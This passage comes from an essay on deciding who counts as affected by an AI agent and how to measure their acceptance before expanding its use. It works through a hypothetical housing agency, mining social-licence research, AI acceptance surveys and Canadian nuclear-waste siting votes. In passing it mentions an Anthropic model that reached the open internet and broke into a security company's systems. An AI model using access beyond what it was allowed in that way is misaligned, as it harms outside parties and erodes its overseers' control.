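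The principle also covers plumbers, housing officers and families on the waiting list, who might get a home sooner if the agency evicted more people. If 4,000 families are waiting and each has one vote, as each tenant does, the tenants in arrears fall from 10 per cent of the vote to about 7 per cent, and people who could gain from their eviction outnumber them four to one. The agency could give some groups more weight, but it would first have to explain why the waiting families should vote at all. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives an example of why an interest may not be enough to justify a vote. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters enormously to each of them, yet none of them should get a vote on it. Likewise, the waiting families' real interest in a tenant's home doesn't give them a right to a say in whether she keeps it.

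The all-subjected principle is narrower. It gives a say only to people over whom the decision-maker claims authority, such as those who must obey a law. It would include the tenants, whom the agency can order to pay and can take to court, and exclude the plumbers and the people on the waiting list.

The principle also excludes people who ought to count. A tenant's partner whose name isn't on the tenancy agreement may owe the agency nothing, but she loses her home in the same eviction. The security company was never under Anthropic's authority, so the principle would give it no say even though a model broke into its systems. Automation would also change how the housing agency uses its power to start proceedings, because it could open many more cases and might open them before anyone had read the file. But its staff already have that power, so under a strict reading of the principle, the agency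 could reasonably argue that its plan subjects nobody to anything new.

Neither principle by itself produces a sensible list for a gate. The agency would do better to give people different kinds of say depending on what the agent can do to them. Anyone facing serious harm that is hard to undo, including the tenant's partner, belongs in the group whose acceptance the gate measures. People with less at stake may need only notice, a chance to comment and a way to get mistakes corrected.

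### Drawing the boundary in practice

The housing agency could use four steps to decide who counts as affected. These steps draw on questions that Shi and DiFranzo propose for checking an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo have not yet evaluated their proposals on working systems.

The agency starts by listing every action the agent's permissions allow, including those it doesn't expect the agent to take. A login that lets the agent read a rent account may also let it change the tenant's phone number. The list should also include any route to the open internet, because an open connection put outside companies within reach of Anthropic's models.

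The agency then traces whom each action affects. Starting proceedings affects the tenant, everyone who lives with her and anyone who has guaranteed her rent. Booking a repair helps one tenant and may delay another. As the grid experiments suggest, the agency should also consider the agent's objective, because an agent told to collect as much rent as possible may treat tenants differently from one told to keep them in their homes. The agency should keep tracing effects even after another person makes an independent decision. A judge may decide whether the agent's notice leads to an eviction, so stopping at that decision would exclude the tenants who could lose their homes.

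The third step is to rank the effects by severity and by how easily the agency can reverse them. Shi and DiFranzo advise judging reversal by its consequences and not just by whether a command has an undo button. The agency can cancel a mistaken arrears case in seconds, but that won't help a frightened tenant who has already taken out an expensive loan to pay a debt she never owed. The ranking might look like this:

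| Permitted action | Whom it changes | Severity | Can the agency reverse it? | Kind of say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about rent | The tenant who asked | Usually low | Usually, by correcting the answer | Notice and a way to correct errors |
| Book a repair | The tenant who gets the appointment and those who wait longer | Low for a dripping tap, high for a broken boiler in winter | Often, until the appointment passes | Notice, comment and a quick complaints route |
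| Start arrears proceedings | Tenants in arrears, their households and guarantors | High | Only in part | Acceptance measured by the gate |
| Contact outside computer systems | People and companies the agency can't list | Unknown | Unknown | A representative, and strict limits on access |

The agency shouldn't do the ranking alone, because it has an interest in ranking effects as mild and avoiding a consultation. A tenants' association could check the result and challenge it.

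Finally, the agency names a representative for the people it can't list, perhaps from a legal advice charity that doesn't depend on the agency for money. She hasn't asked these people whether they accept the plan, so the agency shouldn't count her agreement as theirs. Her job is to demand limits before the agent gets new powers. In Anthropic's case, somebody in this role could have asked whether a real company used the fictional name and whether anyone had checked the internet connection. Anthropic concluded that such a check would have helped expose the problem sooner.

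Once the agent is running, the representative needs access to its records, because the people it reaches may not notice that it has affected them. She also needs a public address where a stranger can complain without a tenancy number or an account. When she finds a group that the agent keeps affecting, the agency can add them to its list and ask them directly before the next expansion.

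## How can acceptance be measured?

An organisation that knows whom its AI agent affects can measure their acceptance through a survey, a deliberative forum, a binding vote, or records of how people behave after the agent starts work. A survey about one specific plan is usually the most practical basis for an acceptance gate, because it gives a percentage to compare with the threshold. But that percentage depends on how the question is worded, and it can be badly misleading when many people don't answer.

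Researchers have worked for well over a decade on measuring acceptance of mining projects. Their scales and models help explain why people accept a project, but they don't specify how much acceptance it needs before it may go ahead.

### Levels of social licence

In 2011 Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, described social licence as a pyramid with four levels. At the lowest level, people withhold or withdraw the licence. The higher levels are acceptance, approval and psychological identification, in which people see their own future as tied to the project's. Williams and Walton (2013), in *The Social Licence to Operate and Coal Seam Gas Development*, explain how a company moves up. People accept a project once they consider it legitimate, which here means they see some chance that the company will address their concerns and that they will benefit. They approve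 of it if the company also proves credible by listening, keeping its promises and dealing fairly. Identification requires a high level of trust.

An acceptance gate for the hypothetical housing agency would require acceptance, but not approval or identification.

Boutilier and Thomson later revised the model around four factors. The last column below applies each one to a tenant who is behind on rent.

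| Factor | What people believe when it is present | What happens without it | What the tenant might ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic legitimacy | The project benefits them | Most people withhold the licence | What do I gain if the agent starts cases? |
| Socio-political legitimacy | The project helps the region, respects its way of life and acts fairly | Approval becomes less likely | Is this a fair way for a landlord to treat people? |
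| Interactional trust | The company listens, responds and keeps its promises | Approval becomes less likely | Will anyone reply if I dispute the debt? |
| Institutionalised trust | The company and the community's organisations have a lasting regard for each other's interests | Identification becomes unlikely | Does the agency take the tenants' association seriously? |

The model treats personal benefit as the minimum condition for acceptance, which suits a mine that can offer jobs and contracts. But a tenant in arrears may gain nothing from an agent that starts proceedings against her. Under this model, most people in her position would not accept the agent, even if the agency treated them politely.

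Williams and Walton also report a common criticism that writers on social licence treat "the community" as having one set of interests. In the gas-producing part of Queensland they reviewed, a farmer with wells on his land had different worries from a shopkeeper in town, so a single level of acceptance for the whole district would not have described either of them well.

### Boutilier's 12-item scale

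A researcher needs a questionnaire to place people on such levels. In *From metaphor to management tool* (2012), Boutilier, Black and Thomson reported on one they had been developing since 2009 and had tested in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. *A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) describes a version with 12 statements.

He had asked people with a stake in mining and infrastructure projects in various countries whether they agreed with a larger set of statements. He then used factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to rise and fall together. He repeated the analysis, dropping statements until he had 12 that formed a single, consistent group. To validate the scale, he compared its results with qualitative estimates of each project's social licence. He also considered whether it helped companies devise strategies that lowered their social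 and political risks.

High consistency is easier to achieve than it sounds. Researchers often measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* is roughly:

> alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Twelve statements with an average correlation of only 0.3 between them give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, which most researchers would call good. A high alpha shows that the answers are correlated, but it can't show that they measure acceptance, because twelve statements about whether the landlord's staff are pleasant might have an equally high alpha.

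Using factor analysis to select statements also affects what the scale can detect. A statement such as "I could say no without getting into trouble" might have little to do with how much people trust a company, and factor analysis would then tend to remove it. But an agency needs to know whether tenants felt free to refuse before it relies on their answers.

The scale measures people's relationship with whoever proposes the project, particularly trust and justice. A tenant may trust her landlord and still not want an AI agent to start a case against her, so the agency would have to ask about the agent separately. The scale was also validated by reduced risk to the project, which is a weakness here because tenants in arrears pose little risk to the agency even if they all object.

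An average score also doesn't show what share of people accept the deployment, which is the figure needed to decide whether to expand it. If 500 tenants give the lowest score on a five-point scale and 500 give the highest, the average is 3, the same as if all 1,000 were neutral.

### Why people accept a mine

Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, tried to explain acceptance as well as measure it. In a longitudinal study in an Australian mining region, they examined the mine's negative effects on social infrastructure (such as housing and medical care), the quality of people's contact with company staff, and whether people felt the staff dealt with them fairly (procedural fairness). They also measured how far people trusted the company and accepted its operations.

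The researchers used path analysis, which estimates a chain of relationships. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of perceived fairness goes with 0.5 points more trust, and each extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points more acceptance. Each extra point of perceived fairness then goes with 0.3 points (0.5 × 0.6) more acceptance through trust. Any effect of fairness that bypasses trust would appear as a separate path.

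Moffat and Zhang found that all three influences were significantly linked to acceptance through trust. People seem to have judged whether the company was trustworthy from their experience of it, and then decided whether to accept the mine based on that judgement. An earlier study of the gas industry in Queensland's Surat Basin, by Moffat and other colleagues, found that trust was the only consistent predictor of acceptance (summarised in Williams and Walton).

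Path analysis does not prove which factor causes which. Repeated measurement helps, because a judgement people made last year can't result from something that happened this year. But it doesn't rule out a common cause. Someone whose brother works at the mine may find the staff fairer, trust the company more and accept the mine, all because of the brother's job.

*On granting a social license to operate*, a master's thesis by Kleene (2020), replicated the model with data that a consultancy project had gathered near a mine in southern Portugal. Kleene found that the mine's positive impacts had more influence than its negative ones, and that trust in the company's competence and trust in its integrity had different effects. Separating the two kinds of trust is useful for AI agents because capability evaluations mainly address competence. Excellent test results might convince a tenant that the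 agent can read a rent account, but leave her convinced that the landlord will use it to get rid of people.

Zhang, Moffat and colleagues applied the approach in Australia, China and Chile in *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*. They added two possible influences on trust in the mining industry, which were the fair distribution of its benefits and people's confidence in how it is governed. For the housing agency, the equivalent of confidence in governance might be whether tenants think a regulator or court would correct the agent's mistakes.

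*How do natural resource dependent firms gain and lose a social licence?* (Dumbrell, Adamson and colleagues, 2021) compared 47 published cases from 25 countries. It tested ten conditions, including economic benefits, consultation, compensation and protests, and found that none was necessary for a social licence, in the sense that no project had a licence without it. This counts against any universal checklist, but it doesn't contradict Moffat and Zhang, because trust was not among the ten conditions.

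Dumbrell and colleagues found a combination of conditions that was reliably associated with keeping a licence. It included economic benefits beyond the firm and adequate consultation, but also little media coverage, few protests, and a lack of clear and enforced property rights. The last three could describe a contented community, or one with no journalists nearby and no legal claim to defend. A researcher who relies on published cases may not be able to tell which.

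The housing agency can draw on this research by asking tenants about fairness and trust. If acceptance is low, their answers may show whether they object to the agent, the landlord or the policy of starting proceedings at all. The agency shouldn't count high trust as acceptance, because a trusting tenant may still say no.

### No agreed definition

All these instruments depend on how their designers define social licence, and designers disagree. Breakey describes some definitions that require negotiation as well as acceptance, some that require a substantive standard such as sustainable development, and some based on how well an industry fits a community's expectations. A mine could pass under one definition and fail under another. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* objects that people use a concept with no agreed meaning to deny the validity of properly authorised legal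 decisions.

In *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023) warn that each method of measuring social licence is tied to one conception of it and may miss elements that matter in others. Of the 51 papers they could examine that offered a framework or model of social licence, they judged that 30 added a component or relationship that earlier frameworks lacked. They also note that researchers have not settled how to weigh stakeholders' conflicting views.

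A focus on place is another source of bias. *The Social Licence to Operate and the legitimacy of resource extraction*, by Meesters, Wostyn and colleagues, finds that the literature tends to concentrate on local stakeholders. A questionnaire based on that literature may ask about "the region" or "our community", terms that mean little to people connected only by being affected by the same agent.

An acceptance gate avoids much of this dispute because it measures only the answers to a particular question, which anyone can read and criticise.

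### What surveys about AI have found

Surveys show that people find some uses of AI much more acceptable than others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans, a sample representative by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 of 100 AI uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

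The uses closest to arrears proceedings all fell below the neutral point of 4:

| Use | Average rating | Participants who called it risky | Participants who said it reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Acting as judge in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 67% |
| Determining eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
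| Issuing traffic tickets and minor penalties automatically | 3.70 | 55% | 52% |

Eriksson and colleagues could predict a use's average rating from the proportions of participants who called it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability. They fitted their model to 99 uses, predicted the one they had left out, and repeated this for every use. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. For uses by organisations, with each proportion written as a number between 0 and 1, the fitted formula was:

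> rating = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

For AI judges in civil disputes, the formula gives 2.54, close to the actual average of 2.64. For benefits eligibility, it gives 4.06, while participants' average was 3.59. That error is under half a point, but it makes an unacceptable use appear barely acceptable. An agency could use the formula to spot likely objections, but not to replace the survey.

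The 91.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because the same participants ticked the qualities and gave the ratings. Someone who disliked a use may have ticked "risky" to match. When the researchers gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the explained variation fell to 46.6%. The formula also predicts only average ratings. Differences between uses accounted for just 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so differences between participants, along with noise, mattered a great deal.

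*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at its respondents. It surveyed 197 people recruited to be diverse in age and ethnicity. About half considered AI in five jobs, and the rest considered five personal health uses. For each use, participants said whether "a technology like this" should be developed and whether they would use it.

The researchers coded yes as 1 and no as −1, so their averages convert into percentages. About 83% of participants thought an AI for IT support should be developed, compared with 52% for an AI lawyer and 38% for an AI primary school teacher. Participants were most divided over four uses, including an AI that decides who qualifies for government help. One condition that could change a participant's mind about that use was that the AI only screen applications and leave the decisions to people.

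The choice of question also mattered, since 63% said an AI telemarketer should be developed but only 46% said they would use one. The second question is odd here because the people who receive telemarketing calls don't usually choose the service. It is like asking a tenant whether she would use the agent that starts a case against her.

Across the five jobs, women and other participants who were not men were about 24 percentage points less likely than comparable men to say the AI should be developed. Participants who reported frequent discrimination were about 18 points less likely to say so than those who reported a moderate amount. People who used generative AI more often were more accepting, while those who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the study tested many characteristics with about 100 people in each half. Eriksson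 and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting, though the correlation was modest (0.22). Experience may reassure people, or people who already like AI may use it more.

These differences make it risky for the housing agency to hear only from tenants who find an online form easy. If frequent AI users are both more accepting and more likely to reply, the survey will overstate acceptance.

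*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026 about chatbots and robots that respond to people's feelings and situations. The survey described 12 scenarios, including an agent that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls and one that suggests a break to somebody overwhelmed with work. For each scenario, participants said whether they would seek the service for themselves, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it.

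Respondents' gladness for others exceeded their own willingness to seek the service by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap appeared in every scenario. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap arises because some people don't need the service, as when someone without an elderly parent is asked about a fall alarm. But the gap is another reason to survey the 1,000 tenants in arrears rather than all 10,000.

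Acceptance again varied among participants. The quarter who rated their own knowledge of AI lowest scored 0.45 on seeking the services for themselves, while the quarter who rated it highest scored 0.72.

Mathur and colleagues told participants to assume that each agent performed at least as well as an average person, so that they could focus on whether people wanted the agent at all. But in Mun's study, the most common reason people gave for changing their minds was how well the AI worked, which appeared in 53% of answers. An agency that asks tenants to assume the agent works well would remove one of their main grounds for refusing it.

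All three studies recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel that pays its members to take surveys, and asked them about imagined uses. The results show which features of a plan are likely to matter but, like national polls, they can't replace a survey of the agency's own tenants.

### Writing the question

The agency therefore has to write its own question. A version for the 1,000 tenants in arrears might read as follows, with the test results invented like the rest of the example:

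> The agency wants to let an AI agent, a computer program that can act by itself, start proceedings against tenants who owe rent. The agent would check your rent account. It could then send you a formal notice, which is the first step towards court, before any member of staff had read your file. It could not evict you, because only a court can order that.
>
> At present, a housing officer reads your file and decides whether to send the notice. If too few tenants accept the plan, officers will carry on doing this.
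>
> In a test on 500 past cases, the agent would have sent 6 notices by mistake. Officers had sent 9.
>
> You are free to say no, or not to answer. The agency will not see what you say. Your choice will not affect your tenancy, your repairs or how the agency treats your debt.
>
> Are you willing to let the agency use the agent in this way?
>
> Yes / No / Don't know

The first paragraph describes what the agent may do and leaves out phrases such as "improve our services". It says that no one will have read the file, because loss of accountability was a common worry in Eriksson's study and a tenant might not guess that staff would be absent. It also says that the agent can't evict anyone, because some tenants would otherwise refuse something the agency isn't proposing. It mentions court because other tenants would otherwise accept a notice they mistook for a reminder.

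People compare a proposal with what they think will happen if they refuse it. A tenant who thinks a refusal will end all arrears cases has a good reason to say no, and one who fears it will mean harsher treatment has a reason to say yes. The question must therefore include an accurate description of what happens after a refusal, including whether the board may overrule the tenants.

The test results let tenants judge the agent's competence for themselves. Reporting the officers' mistakes as well gives tenants a comparison, without which the agent's figure of 6 could look alarming or trivial. An outside body should check both figures, since the agency could choose easy cases.

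The statement of the right to refuse comes before the question so that tenants read it before they answer. It names the tenancy, repairs and the debt because a landlord could use them to punish someone, and because a general promise of confidentiality might not reassure a person who owes money to the organisation making it. The outside survey firm should hold the answers and give the agency only totals.

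"Willing" matches the definition of acceptance better than "support" or "approve". The question includes "your file" because people may tolerate for others what they would refuse for themselves. The "don't know" option lets unsure tenants say so instead of guessing, and the agency should decide beforehand that it doesn't count as a yes.

Tenants who answer no could then be asked whether they would be willing if an officer had to read the file and approve each notice. Their answers would help the agency design a different plan, but it can't count them as yes answers to this one.

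### What 62% acceptance shows

Suppose the agency sets the threshold at 60% this time and the survey firm invites all 1,000 tenants in arrears. 400 tenants answer, and 248 of them, or 62%, say yes. This result does not show that the condition for expanding deployment has been met, because the 600 tenants who did not answer may have different views.

One problem is sampling error, the difference between a sample and the whole population that arises by chance. If the 400 were a random sample from a large population, the standard error would be:

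> √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 57% to 67%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. This interval includes values below 60%, so the true level of acceptance could be below the threshold. Correcting for the large share of people sampled, 400 of 1,000, narrows the interval to about 58% to 66%, which still includes values below 60%.

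The agency should decide before the survey whether the threshold applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval. If it applies to the estimate, a small survey can meet it by luck. When true acceptance in a large population is 55%, a random sample of 50 people shows 60% or more over a quarter of the time. A sample of 400 does so about one time in 40. Using the lower end makes a lucky pass less likely and gives the agency a reason to pay for a larger sample. With 400 answers and the wider interval, the agency would need 259 yes answers, or about 65%.

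Non-response is the larger problem. The interval is valid only if the 600 tenants who didn't answer resemble the 400 who did, which is doubtful. Some tenants may leave the envelope unopened because they expect a demand for money. Others may read English poorly, suspect that the landlord will see their answers, or have moved in with relatives.

If the agency assumes nothing about the 600 silent tenants, it can calculate only a range for acceptance. The rate would be 24.8% (248 out of 1,000) if all of them had said no and 84.8% (848 out of 1,000) if all of them had said yes. The range is 60 points wide because 60% of the tenants are missing. For acceptance to reach 60% of everyone invited, 352 of the silent tenants, or 59% of them, would have to be willing. If only half were, acceptance would be 54.8%.

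More answers would narrow the range, but slowly. If acceptance among those who replied stayed at 62%, 968 of the 1,000 tenants would have to answer before the lowest possible acceptance rate among all tenants reached 60%. Few surveys have response rates near 97%.

The agency could instead weight the answers, so that if young tenants replied less often, each young tenant's answer would count for more. Weighting works only if the young tenants who replied think like those who didn't. It can't correct for fear of the landlord if fearful tenants of every age stayed silent.

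A better remedy is to pick 100 of the 600 at random and try hard to reach them through visits, phone calls and interpreters. Someone from an independent advice charity would be a better visitor than a housing officer. Suppose all 100 answer and 45 accept. The agency can then estimate that 270 of the 600 would accept. Adding the 248 who accepted in the original survey gives 518 out of 1,000, or about 52%, with an interval of roughly 46% to 57%. That is too low to allow the expansion, although the 400 original replies had suggested it could go ahead.

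The agency could also count every missing answer as a refusal. This rule is simple and gives the agency a strong reason to reach people, but 600 tenants would have to say yes before it could expand the agent's use, and tenants who don't reply because they don't care either way would count against expansion. If the agency counted only the replies, it could instead benefit from a survey that its most worried tenants never complete.

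### Surveys, forums, votes and behaviour

Unlike a survey, a deliberative forum gives tenants time to understand the plan and suggest conditions, as participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents did. But if 60 tenants attend and 62% of them accept, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether acceptance among all tenants meets a 60% threshold. Participants are also no longer typical after a day with experts, so their final views show what informed tenants might think, not what most tenants think now. Getting tenants to attend is especially difficult here, because those who come to a meeting for tenants in arrears reveal their debt to the neighbours.

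Tenants have a reason to learn about the plan and take part in a binding vote because they know their answers will decide the matter. A secret ballot also protects them from the landlord. Some tenants may still not vote, and the voting rules only settle in advance how to treat their missing answers. A ballot also shows little about why people voted as they did, and it may force them to accept or reject a whole package when they would judge its parts differently.

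Measuring behaviour has the advantage that people are responding to a real agent. The agency could count complaints, requests for a human officer, and opt-outs if it offers them. But low counts don't always mean that people accept the agent. In Stuart and colleagues' model, people take in information, form a judgement about a project and may then act on it, and only the action affects the organisation. People who suppress their objections or lack power can therefore disapprove of a project without affecting the organisation. A tenant may be afraid to complain, not know that an agent sent the notice, or not find the opt-out form on the last page. Counts can also overstate opposition to the agent, since a complaint about it may really be about the size of the debt.

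| Instrument | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How many people say they accept a described plan, and how answers vary | People who don't reply, fear of answering honestly, views that would change with more information |
| Deliberative forum | Informed opinions, reasons, and conditions that would make a plan acceptable | The current views of most affected people, and people who can't or won't attend |
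| Binding vote | A decision by those who take part, with consequences they know in advance | Reasons, strength of feeling, and the views of people who don't vote |
| Observed behaviour | Responses to the agent in practice, including problems no one predicted | Silent objections, people who don't know about the agent, and acceptance before it starts |

Tenants' behaviour can't be used to decide whether the agent may start proceedings for the first time, because it would have to start them before anybody had accepted that it should. The agency could instead hold a small forum to find out what worries tenants, revise the plan and the wording of the question, and then survey all 1,000 tenants or hold a vote. If the agent is then allowed to start proceedings, complaints and requests for a human officer can show when to ask tenants again, provided that every notice states that an AI agent sent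 it and explains how to object.

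## What happened when communities could refuse nuclear waste sites and data centres?

In 2024, three Canadian communities that were free to refuse a nuclear waste site voted to continue the process of hosting one. In Sweden, two municipalities refused and a third later accepted. American voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

The Canadian and American votes were held under different conditions, so they don't show that people prefer nuclear waste sites to data centres. The Canadian communities had spent about a decade learning about the project, and places that lost interest had dropped out before anyone voted. Most of the American votes were on whether to restrict data centres, often in places where people were already fighting about them.

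All of these places were actual or possible host communities, asked to accept a facility that would mostly benefit others. The tenants of the invented housing agency are in a similar position, because the agency would get most of the savings from an AI agent that starts arrears proceedings.

### Canada's search for a willing host

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit funded by the nuclear industry, plans to bury the country's used reactor fuel 650 to 800 metres underground. The government approved this method in 2007, before anyone had picked a site. In 2010 the NWMO began looking for an informed and willing community to host the site.

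Twenty-two communities had expressed an interest in learning more by 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Canadian town declares willingness to host repository*. Eleven went on to a second phase of study. By the end of 2019 two areas of Ontario remained, one between the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation in the north-west and the other in the municipality of South Bruce in the south-west. The NWMO narrowed the list through technical studies as well as talks with residents, so the fall from 22 to two doesn't show how many communities refused.

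Each community then chose its own way to establish whether it was willing.

Ignace started by asking residents how they wanted to decide. Braun (2021), in *Township of Ignace Willingness Decision Project*, reports 166 responses. Residents wanted a fair, transparent and confidential process, with enough time for seasonal residents and people who work out of town to take part. The question was sensible, but NWMO, which hoped for a yes, had staff on the working group that guided the consultation, and so helped design the process. Ignace then let everyone aged 16 or over vote. A volunteer committee considered the result alongside other evidence of residents' views and advised the council, which unanimously declared the township willing on 10 July 2024.

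South Bruce held a conventional referendum that October. Bayshore Broadcasting reported that the question was whether voters were in favour of the municipality "declaring South Bruce to be a willing host" for the proposed repository. Under Ontario law, the result would bind the council if more than half of eligible voters took part. The yes side won by 78 votes, 1,604 to 1,526, according to CTV News' *South Bruce residents vote in favour of hosting nuclear waste project*.

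Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation announced its members' decision in November. Its chief said they had voted "overwhelmingly" to continue, CKNX News Today reported. The NWMO's announcement, *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (2024), contains no vote count.

| Community | Votes counted | Yes, as a share of votes | Yes, as a share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
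| Ignace | 640 of an estimated 1,035 | 77.3% | 48% |
| South Bruce | 3,130 of 4,525 | 51.2% | 35% |
| Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation | Not in the announcement | "Overwhelmingly" in favour | Not in the announcement |

The yes vote fell short of a majority of eligible voters in both municipalities. Under the 60 per cent threshold from the housing example, Ignace would have passed and South Bruce would have failed if the threshold applied to votes cast. Both would have failed if it applied to all eligible voters.

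South Bruce's turnout rule also gave opponents a reason not to vote. If about 870 of them had stayed at home, turnout would have fallen below half and the result would not have bound the council, even though the yes share would have risen to about 71%. An agency that sets a minimum turnout for a tenant vote could create the same incentive.

### What a yes committed them to

None of the three votes approved construction. Ignace had agreed only to remain a potential host, and its council said the resolution did not guarantee that the NWMO would choose the township or that the township would host the repository.

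South Bruce's vote required the council to formally notify the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) that the municipality was willing. The two had already signed a hosting agreement. The NWMO said at the time that the agreement set out what would happen if it chose South Bruce, and how the municipality would leave the process if it was unwilling or not selected. Residents could therefore read the terms before they voted. Ignace had also signed its agreement before its council declared the township willing. Both agreements included payments, so the results may reflect more than goodwill.

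Wabigoon Lake was the most explicit about the limits of its decision. Its members agreed to a phase of detailed environmental and technical studies, but World Nuclear News' *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation says yes to next phase of repository process* reports that the vote did not approve the project. The Nation is running its own assessment and approval process alongside the federal one, according to the Government of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository* page.

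The NWMO announced on 28 November 2024 that it had chosen the north-western site, near Ignace. South Bruce's vote was not enough to secure the other site, because the NWMO also needed the consent of Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which hadn't set a date for its decision. The NWMO also had to weigh safety and transport, so its choice does not show that Ignace won the project because of its bigger majority.

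### The dispute over who had to consent

The NWMO recognised two host communities for the chosen site, Ignace and Wabigoon Lake. Other First Nations say it should have asked them too.

Eagle Lake First Nation went to court in December 2024, arguing in its *Notice of Application* (2024) that the site lies in its traditional territory, where its members hunt, fish and gather, and that it shares this land with Wabigoon Lake because the two were once a single nation. Eagle Lake says it met the NWMO at least ten times between 2017 and 2024 and repeatedly asked for host status, but never received the criteria. It alleges that the NWMO turned it down because the NWMO expected it to oppose the site.

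These are one side's allegations, and one looks weak. According to the application, Eagle Lake's reserve, about 79 km from the site, is only marginally farther away than the two hosts, but World Nuclear News puts Ignace at 43 km and Wabigoon Lake at 21 km. Still, the claim to the territory doesn't depend on where the reserve is, and the complaint about missing criteria would be serious at any distance. If a proposer can leave out a group because it is likely to refuse, the votes of the remaining groups are little evidence of acceptance.

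The NWMO had made the problem harder for itself by promising broadly, in its reconciliation policy, to seek the free, prior and informed consent of "impacted Indigenous peoples" (Warren Bernauer and Elysia Petrone, opinion article in Policy Options, 2025). Days before the NWMO announced its choice, the Assembly of First Nations, a national body, urged it to obtain consent from all the nations affected, including those along the transport routes and in the same watershed. The NWMO had instead treated the nearest communities as the decision-makers.

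The disagreement widened in 2026, when the federal impact assessment began. The first round drew nearly 900 comments, including submissions from 22 First Nations, according to *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository must obtain consent*, a Link2Build article by three academics who favour wider consent. Nipissing First Nation objected that the process treats consent as a local matter, although the whole region and later generations would share the risk. The academics say the NWMO's reply did not directly address whether more nations have a right to refuse. The NWMO has said that it chose the site after extensive technical study and community engagement, and that Eagle Lake is an important community it wants to work with.

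Some non-Indigenous neighbours have a similar complaint. Arts Incubator, a local group critical of the process, says that the settlements of Dyment and Borups Corners are only 10 to 13 km from the site but have no host status. They have no municipal government, which may help explain why nobody signed an agreement with them. The city of Dryden, which provides services to the surrounding region, has no hosting agreement either. nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026) reported that Dryden's council decided in October 2026 to oppose federal plans to speed up the project. Dryden did not say that it opposed the repository itself, but its mayor said the NWMO had not adequately addressed the effects on the city.

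Those federal plans could change what the earlier votes mean. In June 2026 the government proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest, which would move the regulatory focus "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed", according to a government statement in World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026). Wabigoon Lake's members had voted to find out whether the project was safe and suitable. They might reasonably object if the federal government treated that question as settled before the studies were finished. The Nation's own approval process continues, but Eagle Lake argues in its application that no later federal decision will give host communities another veto. If so, the vote committed Wabigoon Lake to more than its cautious wording suggests.

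In early November the repository was still only a candidate for listing. Melgund Recreation's *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation* (2026) reports that the government had extended the public comment period from 26 October to 15 January 2027. The impact assessment began on 3 July. Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al* lists the court case as ongoing and Wabigoon Lake as now among the respondents, so Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake, two neighbouring nations, are on opposite sides.

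On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal rejected a challenge by Kebaowek First Nation over another Ontario waste site. It held that Canada's law on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples does not add the declaration's standards to existing laws. The ruling could weaken Eagle Lake's argument based on the declaration, but Eagle Lake can still rely on its other grounds, the constitution and the NWMO's own promises.

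The NWMO can fairly say that it had to limit which communities got a vote, since trucks or trains would carry the waste past many of them. It would have a better defence if it had published its criteria in 2010 and let an independent body hear appeals from the communities it left out. By 2024, any limit was bound to look as if the NWMO had chosen voters who were likely to agree.

### Yucca Mountain and Sweden

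The United States picked a nuclear waste site before it had a willing host. A 1982 law provided for comparing several sites, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada used its right to object in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection within months. The federal government abandoned the project in 2010 after more than two decades of work.

*Nuclear Waste Facility Siting and Local Opposition*, by the public policy scholar Michael O'Hare (2011), explains why official permission often fails to end conflict over a site. It describes a neighbour deciding whether to accept or oppose a project. Opposing it takes time and money and causes her stress, but makes the project more likely to fail. If she expects the project to do her serious harm, the effort is worthwhile. That calculation doesn't change when the developer obtains a permit or when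 an expert convinces neutral observers that the risk is small. For her to accept the project, she must come to expect a better outcome for herself.

Having more beneficiaries than opponents doesn't necessarily help a developer. O'Hare draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group with a lot to lose has an advantage over a large one whose members each gain a little. Neighbours know one another and can shame those who don't help. Millions of electricity users would each benefit slightly from a waste site, but few will attend a meeting about it.

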